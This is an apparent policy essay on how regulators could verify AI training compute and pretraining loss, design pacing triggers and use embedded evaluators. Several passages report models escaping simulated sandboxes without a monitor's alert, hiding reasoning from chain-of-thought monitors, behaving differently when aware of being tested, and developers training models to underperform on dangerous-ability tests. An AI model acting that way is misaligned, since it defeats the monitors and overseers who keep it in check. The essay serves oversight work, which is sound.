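To test a transcript, an inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A developer that left out some of the training would fail, because the remaining steps would not lead from one checkpoint to the next. If a tenth of the transcript is false, repeating 30 randomly chosen segments exposes it 96 percent of the time. If the run has 1,000 segments, repeating 30 of them takes 3 percent of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is as much as Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.

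Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same results. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors and makes even honest repetitions drift apart. An inspector therefore has to allow for some difference, and a dishonest developer can exploit that allowance. Jia and colleagues proposed a similar proof of training in 2021, and other researchers soon made false transcripts that passed. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the drift by recording how the original run rounded its numbers, and got identical results on three kinds of Nvidia chip. Their largest model was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Kimi K2 has about 8,500 times as many.

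In a 2025 review of the field, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They found that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against a determined attacker.

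Some of the components exist. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed statement of which chip it is and what firmware it runs, but not of how many operations it has performed for each model. Karvonen and colleagues published a test in 2025 that recomputes a sample of a model's answers with the same random seed and compares the tokens. They designed it to check that a provider runs the model it sells, but it could also help an inspector confirm that chips declared for serving customers did that work. In 2026 the companies made more progress on methods that rely on people, by letting evaluators work on their premises.

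### Keeping an operation count low

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without falsifying anything by splitting the work into training runs that each fall below it. It might train ten specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and combine them. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere published such methods in 2022 and 2024, which train copies of one model separately on different subjects and then combine them into a single model. Training the ten models takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but a developer that reports each run separately reports ten runs below the European threshold.

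Inspectors who look only for large clusters will miss a training run that is split between sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. A developer could also hand a half-trained model to a partner company to finish.

An inspector can find all of these from a complete transcript, because it begins with random parameters. The inspector can trace the final model back through every model it came from and add up the operations. If the transcript begins with parameters that already predict text well, it is missing a run.

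Using synthetic data shifts some computation from training to generating text. Because the European guidelines exempt publicly accessible data, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to generate a dataset, publish it and train on it without counting those operations, though its competitors could then use the data too. From outside, a cluster generating training text looks like one serving customers, since both run a finished model. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to compare the number of tokens the cluster produced with the number that customers received.

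Distillation takes even less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much stronger R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained the same base model with large-scale RL instead. Assuming 10,000 tokens per example, one pass over the examples takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the base model's pretraining compute.

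Neither an accurate operation count nor the base model's loss would show where the student model's ability came from. If the teacher belongs to another company, that company may notice millions of systematic queries. If a developer distills its own unreleased model, the only outside sign is that a small model seems too good for its compute. An auditor with access to the training data can check the source of the answers.

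### What checking a loss requires

Anyone with enough hardware can measure the loss of a base model whose developer has published the parameters. Ivanov did this for the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, and left out DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it was too large for the machine. Some developers publish only the post-trained version, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so outsiders have no base model to test.

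For open models, loss is easier to check than compute. The published files show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it trained on. Moonshot says Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If the true number were 31 trillion, the compute would be twice as high, but nobody could tell from the files alone.

The reverse is true of closed models. An outsider can estimate at least a rough upper limit on their compute, but measuring their loss requires access to the base model or to the probability it assigned to each token, and customers normally get neither. Even Cotra and Denain had to rely on OpenAI's own loss values.

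A developer and an outside evaluator could solve most of this with a fixed sequence of steps. When pretraining ends, the developer calculates a cryptographic hash of the base model, a short string that changes if even one parameter changes, and deposits it with a third party. The third party then releases a secret test text. The evaluator watches the calculation on the company's own machines, using a scoring program that both sides have inspected, and takes away only the result, so the parameters stay with the company. Because the developer deposits the hash before it sees the text, it can't train that checkpoint on the test.

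Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a dataset for testing all the leading companies. They are probably right, but the text is no longer secret from a company once it has been on that company's machines. The third party needs new text for each round, or a sealed computer whose contents the developer cannot read.

The simplest protection against memorization is to test a model on text written after its training ended. The evaluator can keep results comparable by testing older checkpoints on the same text. The evaluator must still find out who wrote the text, because a model will predict unusually well any code or prose that it wrote itself.

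The calculation itself takes little compute. Testing a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 22,500 files of 2,000 tokens each takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour on eight H100s. Repeating 3 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run takes more than 300,000 times as many operations.

The evaluator also has to confirm that the company's product was built from the base model the evaluator tested. Comparing hashes won't work because post-training changes the parameters. But it usually changes them only slightly, so comparing the parameters themselves should reveal whether the developer submitted a weaker model for testing and built its product from a different one. It is harder to detect further pretraining that the developer calls post-training. A second loss test on the finished model wouldn't reliably reveal it, because RL can raise the loss on ordinary text, so the evaluator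 would need the post-training logs.

Cryptography may eventually make the visit unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a model with a particular hash produced particular probabilities, without revealing the model's parameters. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang built such a system for language models, which took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test with 22,500 files would occupy one machine for 234 days, or a hundred machines for a little over two days. The leading models are many times larger, so proofs for them would take longer.

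### Making a loss look worse on purpose

A limit would make companies want a high loss, when they normally want a low one. Kaplan thinks this is one of three drawbacks that a pacing system would have to address. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his view that a developer can worsen the number without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 gives his examples.

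Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of the changes that each training step makes to the parameters, at the end of pretraining. A developer near a limit could submit a checkpoint from before this reduction and make the reduction during post-training instead. If the reduction lowers the figure by 0.04, a model heading for 0.69 would measure 0.73 and stay above a limit of 0.70.

A developer can also add a training objective besides predicting the next token, or replace that objective with something like text diffusion. The model may then do worse on the usual test but just as well after RL. The developer can also format its training data differently from the test data. If every training file began with a header and the test files have none, each test file starts in a way the model didn't see in training.

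Kaplan argues that a limit can push up a company's loss even if the company doesn't set out to cheat. Pretraining involves many legitimate choices, and the limit gives the company a reason to prefer those that raise the loss. Neither its customers nor its staff care about the loss itself. The company has much more to lose by looking weaker on a broad index of ability such as the ECI, because it must either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an audit is more likely to expose the lie.

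The contrast is convincing for general ability but less so for specific dangers. Few customers pay for a model that can design a virus or hack a power station, so a company could train its model to do badly on tests of these abilities and lose hardly any sales. Evaluators therefore have to look for hidden ability in these areas too.

Ivanov's model that never outputs the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity, is an extreme case, but a developer could raise a model's perplexity with a smaller change. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^−50, the average loss rises by 0.05. If the developer instead diverted a tenth of the probability at every step to meaningless tokens, the model's most likely token would stay the same, but the loss would rise by 0.105, more than twice the difference in loss between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's internal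 model.

An evaluator who sees the full probabilities would immediately notice both tricks and could correct for them by removing the affected tokens. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, and propose that technical auditors read the pretraining code and datasets. The auditors might also train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden, for example by reducing the learning rate or training briefly on the format of the test. If a little of this training lowers the loss from 0.74 to 0.69, the developer's figure was misleading.

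Another check is to compare the figure with the developer's own forecasts from smaller runs. If the forecast was 0.69 and the result was 0.74, the engineers would normally look for a fault. If they went straight on to post-training instead, that would suggest the company already knew the reason.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what counts as manipulation. They mention unusual ways of splitting text into tokens and models that learn to predict several tokens at a time. DeepSeek used the second method to train V3 for ordinary engineering reasons, when no limit existed. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that some training data could worsen the loss in a way that more training would hardly undo.

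Even so, they think auditors would most likely notice egregious cases and the rules could improve over time. They also consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety case. That seems right for large distortions, but a developer at a limit could gain from a small one. At OpenAI's recent pace, a distortion of 0.02 equals nearly seven weeks of progress, and an auditor could easily mistake it for an ordinary engineering decision.

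### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these checks need someone who can see training records and use unreleased models. In September 2026, leading companies promised outside evaluators access that covers training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to organize their work around trying to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Claims such as "this run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP" and "this checkpoint has a loss of 0.74" would suit this approach well and are much easier to test than a claim that a model has no hidden goals.

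Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and it names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. For a compute threshold, an evaluator could state publicly that a model is above or below 10^26 FLOP without giving the exact total.

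OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, working under "scoped rules of access" during training, evaluation and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

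An evaluator with access only to agreed models and systems can measure the loss of whatever checkpoint the company provides. The evaluator would need to be free to look through job records and ask engineers about them to find an undeclared run or a better checkpoint that the company withheld.

Evaluators also need access early in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. An evaluator who first sees a model shortly before release also has to reconstruct its compute from records and take the developer's word for which checkpoint was the base model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also wants embedded evaluators to test the company's unreleased models.

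Working inside a company can make evaluators dependent on it. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. Accenture may not meet the last condition, because it formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. The letter also calls for evaluators to disclose what access they had. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so it could tell readers if the company withheld important records.

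The table compares ways of checking the two measures. The errors in loss assume a test of 1,000 to 22,500 files.

| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: estimate from public information | Low | None | A factor of 3 to 30 |
| Compute: chip-hours from cloud bills | Low | Billing records | Often a factor of about 2 if the chips' working speed is unknown; can't separate runs |
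| Compute: training logs with repeated segments | High, around 3 percent of the original run | Training data, code and checkpoints | A few percent for declared runs, but may miss an undeclared one |
| Loss: base model with published parameters | Low | None | 0.002 to 0.01, or much more if the model has memorized the text |
| Loss: new text on the developer's premises | Low | Supervised use of the base model | 0.002 to 0.01 if the developer is honest, 0.05 or more if not |
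| Loss: the same test plus a search for distortion | Moderate, mainly skilled staff and some extra training | Pretraining code, data and the base model | Unknown; small distortions of about 0.02 may remain |

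## Writing a trigger that works

Even if an auditor confirms that a model has a loss of 0.74, the finding has no consequences unless someone has decided in advance what that loss means for the developer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how "pacing" AI development would work. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, sorts proposals by whether the slowdown is conditional, which safeguards it requires, which research inputs it restricts and what someone has to verify. Pachocki's proposal has a condition, the safety milestone, but leaves verification open.

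### One job for each number

Using one threshold to select companies, order tests and stop development would halt many harmless projects if the threshold were low enough to order tests in good time, although companies would have less to calculate. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works tolerably well for selecting providers, but it would have blocked GPT-4 in 2023 if it had been used to stop development.

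The choice of measure also depends on the danger. Kaplan wants above all to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, where AI systems build better AI systems unsupervised. There is good reason for a rule with that aim to measure what AI does inside the company, which a limit on loss affects only indirectly. If the worry is that a member of the public could use a model to attack a power station, the rule should instead depend on tests of whether the model can help with such an attack, and it should apply before release.

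### Before, during and after training

A developer can declare its planned compute and forecast its loss before a run begins. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own codebase from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Regulators would most want a forecast when a developer changes its method, but forecasts are least reliable then.

The loss is measured at the end of pretraining. According to 机器之心, Pachocki considers this timing an advantage because it comes before RL, which may carry its own risks. At that point, a regulator could still prevent the developer from building on the base model.

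Tests of dangerous abilities have to come later, because much of what a finished model can do comes from RL and tools, and they can take a long time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Evaluators can't run a test like that on every checkpoint, but they can measure loss in under an hour and use it to decide when to start the slower tests. Those tests should finish before the company's own staff start using the model, since a model can do harm inside a company long before its release.

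Capability tests are also getting weaker as a last check. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some level. A test cannot show this once the model solves nearly all of it. One suggested remedy is to use unsolved problems, but these reveal little about a model that fails them all. A rule should therefore state what happens when a test is too easy to rule out an ability. The cautious default is to assume the model has it.

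### The number and its margin

The obvious way to set a loss limit is to add a margin to the loss at which danger begins. The middle of Pachocki's range for further transformative abilities is 0.69. If auditors might overlook a distortion of 0.02 and the measurement error is 0.01, the limit should be 0.72. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, would be about four weeks from that limit at the company's recent pace.

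This method's weakness is that it starts from 0.69, and nobody knows what will happen at that loss. A regulator could instead start from the lowest loss at which evaluators have examined a model thoroughly and found its safeguards adequate, and allow one further step down. If that model had a loss of 0.76 and the permitted step were 0.04, the limit would again be 0.72. This version relies on experience, and the regulator only has to judge how far developers may go between examinations. Even a step of 0.04 may be too large, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 0.045 apart and only Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated network.

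Compute thresholds need a margin too. The European Commission tolerates errors of 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^26. To catch every model above 10^26, a regulator with the same tolerance would have to require notice at about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### From a notice to a stop

The consequence should be milder when the link between a number and a danger is less certain. Some of the more promising consequences are stricter than a notice but milder than a stop, such as a wait before a company may use a new model for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for legislation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests perhaps nine months. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 14-day wait would keep a company's researchers about half a point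 behind its newest model. Ninety days would keep them 3.5 points behind, and nine months more than 10.

Another option is to cap the share of a company's chips used to make AI more capable. In an example from AI Futures Project, at least 70 percent must go to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company must publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while more of a waiting period's benefit comes later, as models become better researchers.

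A cap can also respond to a measurement gradually. AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities, for example with the ECI, and adjust the required shares accordingly. This gives developers less reason to cheat. If development must stop at a loss of 0.72, a developer gains about seven weeks by making a loss of 0.71 look like 0.73. If each fall of 0.01 instead reduces the developer's research share by two percentage points, the same distortion lets it keep four more points.

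### What a developer must show to continue

"A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is a research goal, and a company could argue for months about whether it had built one. A usable condition would name a test, a passing score and someone other than the developer to run it.

Whether a model meets a trigger's condition can depend on how the wording treats refusals, as a recent AISI experiment shows. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2, tested in a pre-release version without safeguards, refused. With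 refusals included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs. Mythos 5.2 would therefore meet a condition requiring a rate below 20 percent only if refusals were included.

The stricter count is better for this purpose because the condition concerns the monitor, and a refusal doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught an attempt. The number of attempts also matters. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of attempts like those. If it catches all of 30, they can be equally confident only that it misses fewer than about 10 percent.

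Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. This would give every company a reason to agree quickly, but also to accept weak rules. Agreeing on the test before anyone reaches the threshold would be safer, while companies do not yet know whose model it will stop first.

### How often to revise it

The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the measure moves. A developer moving at OpenAI's earlier rate of 0.022 a year would use up a margin of 0.02 in eleven months. At the recent rate, it would do so in seven weeks. An annual review would have been adequate in 2025 and much too slow in 2026. A review should therefore also happen automatically when any developer's loss falls by an agreed amount.

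Compute thresholds go out of date more predictably. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a threshold represents twice as much ability after less than five months. No legislature can keep up, so the statute would have to either set a schedule for lowering the threshold or let an agency change it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2027 that fell by a factor of three each year would reach about 10^25 in 2029, and would then cover many more small companies unless the law also had a financial test.

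Companies revise their own thresholds faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to move a threshold as its models approach it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the reasons are good or just convenient. A rule could apply such changes only to training runs that begin after the company publishes them.

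Tightening a loss limit is harder than tightening a compute threshold for reporting. Because post-training keeps improving, the regulator would have to raise the limit from 0.72 to, say, 0.74 to hold models' ability steady. Some models that were legal when their developers trained them would then be past the limit. The regulator would have to either exempt them, which favors the developers that moved fastest, or order companies to withdraw products that customers already use.

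### An invented case

The developer, the rules and the results in this example are all invented. The developer's best base model has a loss of 0.76. It plans a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and forecasts a loss of 0.71, with a standard error of 0.01. Three rules apply:

- A developer must report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- It may not train a model past a loss of 0.72 until it has a monitor that passes an agreed test.
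- It must test each new model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it, including its own staff.

The reporting rule requires nothing of the developer, even if its compute exceeds the planned figure by 30 percent, because the total would still be only 7.8 × 10^25.

The loss limit is the obstacle, because the run has an 84 percent chance of ending below 0.72 if forecast errors follow a normal distribution. A regulator could wait for the measured loss, but by then the model would exist, and someone could steal it or use it secretly. Suppose the regulator instead bars any run with more than a 5 percent chance of ending below 0.72. The developer would then need a forecast of at least 0.736. This rule could block runs that would have stayed within the limit, as the original run had a 16 percent chance of doing.

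The developer redesigns the run for a loss of 0.74. If each halving of compute raises the loss by 0.02, the new run takes about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It ends at a loss of 0.735, within the limit. The developer uses the saved 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for RL. The finished model then takes over a well-defended network in 4 of 12 test attempts, whereas the developer's previous model had never succeeded.

| Stage | Compute so far or planned | Loss | Rule that applies | What the developer may do |
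|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 6 × 10^25 | 0.71 forecast | Loss limit | Redesign the run, or pass the monitor test first |
| New plan | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.74 forecast | None | Start pretraining |
| End of pretraining | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.735 measured | None | Start RL |
| End of RL | 6 × 10^25 | Not measured again | Capability tests | Give evaluators access, but nobody else |
| After the tests | 6 × 10^25 | Not measured again | Capability tests | Use the model only once its safeguards are adequate |

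The reporting rule never applies, although both plans exceed 10^25 FLOP and would therefore require a notice under actual European law. The loss limit makes the base model weaker but doesn't reduce the total compute. Only the capability tests detect the new hacking ability.

Throughout, the developer may keep selling its old model, connect it to better tools and let it reason for longer. It may also train that model further with RL, but it must file a report if the total compute passes 10^26 FLOP, and the resulting model must be tested again before anyone uses it.

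### Whether more RL would be more dangerous

The invented developer responded to the limit by moving compute from pretraining into RL. Kaplan expects real developers to do the same, and most companies probably would. It is much less clear whether the resulting models would be more dangerous.

Kaplan's evidence comes partly from audits in which stronger Claude models got lower, and therefore better, scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models would line up in order of strength by chance only one time in 24, so the pattern is probably real. But if Fable 5.2's greater awareness of being tested lowered its score by 0.12, that would account for its entire advantage over Opus 5.5.

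More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which said that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技. A developer that relies more on RL needs more environments and trains harder on each, so it has more chances to reward bad behavior. It could also check the environments more carefully, and a loss limit could require it to do so.

Stronger pretraining has its own danger, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan the model never writes down, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning increases as loss falls. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best.

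This is part of a wider trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Kaplan accepts much of this. According to 机器之心, he acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat harder to read and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. He argues that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and concludes that limiting pretraining while RL continues freely would be the greater risk.

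The disagreement is about whether monitors improve as fast as models get better at avoiding them. AISI's sandbox results suggest they may not, at least for monitors that see only actions, since recent models escaped unnoticed more often than earlier ones. But the newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of attempts, less often than Mythos 5.2, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

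The evidence that better pretraining helps models hide their reasoning is stronger than the evidence that more RL makes them misaligned. Evaluators have measured the first effect directly, while Kaplan's scores compare different base models. A developer could test his claim by giving copies of one base model different amounts of RL and auditing each copy. Until someone does, it would be unwise to limit pretraining and leave RL unregulated.

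### A compute rule that includes RL

A limit on total training compute would change the incentive, because each RL operation would count as much toward the limit as a pretraining operation. If the invented developer had faced a cap of 4 × 10^25 FLOP as well as the loss limit, it could have used only 1.9 × 10^25 on RL after pretraining with 2.1 × 10^25. That is about half the RL compute it actually used. A cap of 10^26 would have made no difference.

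However, RL can add a lot of ability with little compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. A compute cap would prevent very large RL runs but not small, efficient ones, and it would give researchers another reason to make RL efficient. The cap also wouldn't cover experiments, so the company could use the rest of its chips to find better methods.

Company-wide accounting would close that gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify it, and publish the totals, for example every two weeks. Pretraining, experiments, data generation and the attempts a model makes during RL would all count as capabilities work if they help make AI more capable, so a developer would gain nothing by moving work from pretraining to RL. In their illustration, slowing down cuts capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute,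 while serving customers takes 51 percent.

A company would gain from calling its capabilities work something else. Training a model to follow instructions more carefully, for instance, may make it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much than too little, so that companies don't benefit from relabeling. This makes some real safety work more expensive. A company could also rent chips through a partner or buy data generated by someone else's model. Dean and Larsen think robust audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to evade the rule. That would be accurate enough to enforce a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but not a cut from 25 to 20 percent.

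### Several measures together

On November 30, Don't Worry About the Vase criticized Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a specific alternative to loss. Four days later, Kaplan named several. 机器之心 reports that he would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of general ability after post-training (such as the ECI), tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved.

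The index would have shown the gains from RL in o1 and o3 that loss did not show. The evasion tests come closest to Pachocki's reason for wanting a limit. AI's contribution to research comes closest to Kaplan's worry but is the hardest to measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and dividing the work into tasks differently could change the percentage considerably.

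Anthropic already uses a related threshold, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. Outsiders would struggle to check such a finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. An outside evaluator can remeasure loss within hours, but may have to take much of the evidence about research speed on trust.

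A regulator with four measures has to decide how many must flag a model to trigger action. Suppose that each measure misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Warnings needed | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 0.2% | 34% |
| Any two of four | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| All four | 59% | 0.01% |

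A single warning could require more tests, since false alarms at that stage do little harm, and two could delay the model's use. Requiring all four warnings before acting would catch fewer dangerous models than any one measure alone. Combining measures would help less in practice than it would if their errors were independent, because a model that hides its abilities may appear safe on several measures at once.

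The EU AI Act supplements its compute threshold with the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission can use to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

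With these criteria, the Commission could designate an efficient model such as Kimi K2. But someone has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend the decision, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically. User numbers also come too late to prevent harm during training or inside the company. Loss is not one of the criteria, although the Commission can add indicators. A reported loss would help the Commission identify models to examine earlier than benchmarks would.

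Rules can also select companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the main case for this approach in 2025 and suggested annual spending on AI research as a trigger. A company cannot escape such a rule by training more efficiently, moving work into RL or distilling a large model into a small one. Its accountants already calculate the figure, and auditors already check it. The approach also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as security, internal use of models and access for embedded evaluators. Much of the law that Amodei (2026) calls for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* concerns the whole company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

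Spending is a poor guide to when a company should stop, because it doesn't change in response to a model becoming dangerous. A spending test also misses small companies, as does Anthropic's framework. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, and a company that starts from a published or stolen model could spend far less. A legislator could keep the financial test for the expensive duties and require companies of any size to report a model that scores above a set level on a capability index. Running the benchmarks costs little compared with training a strong model, and most developers already run them to advertise their products.
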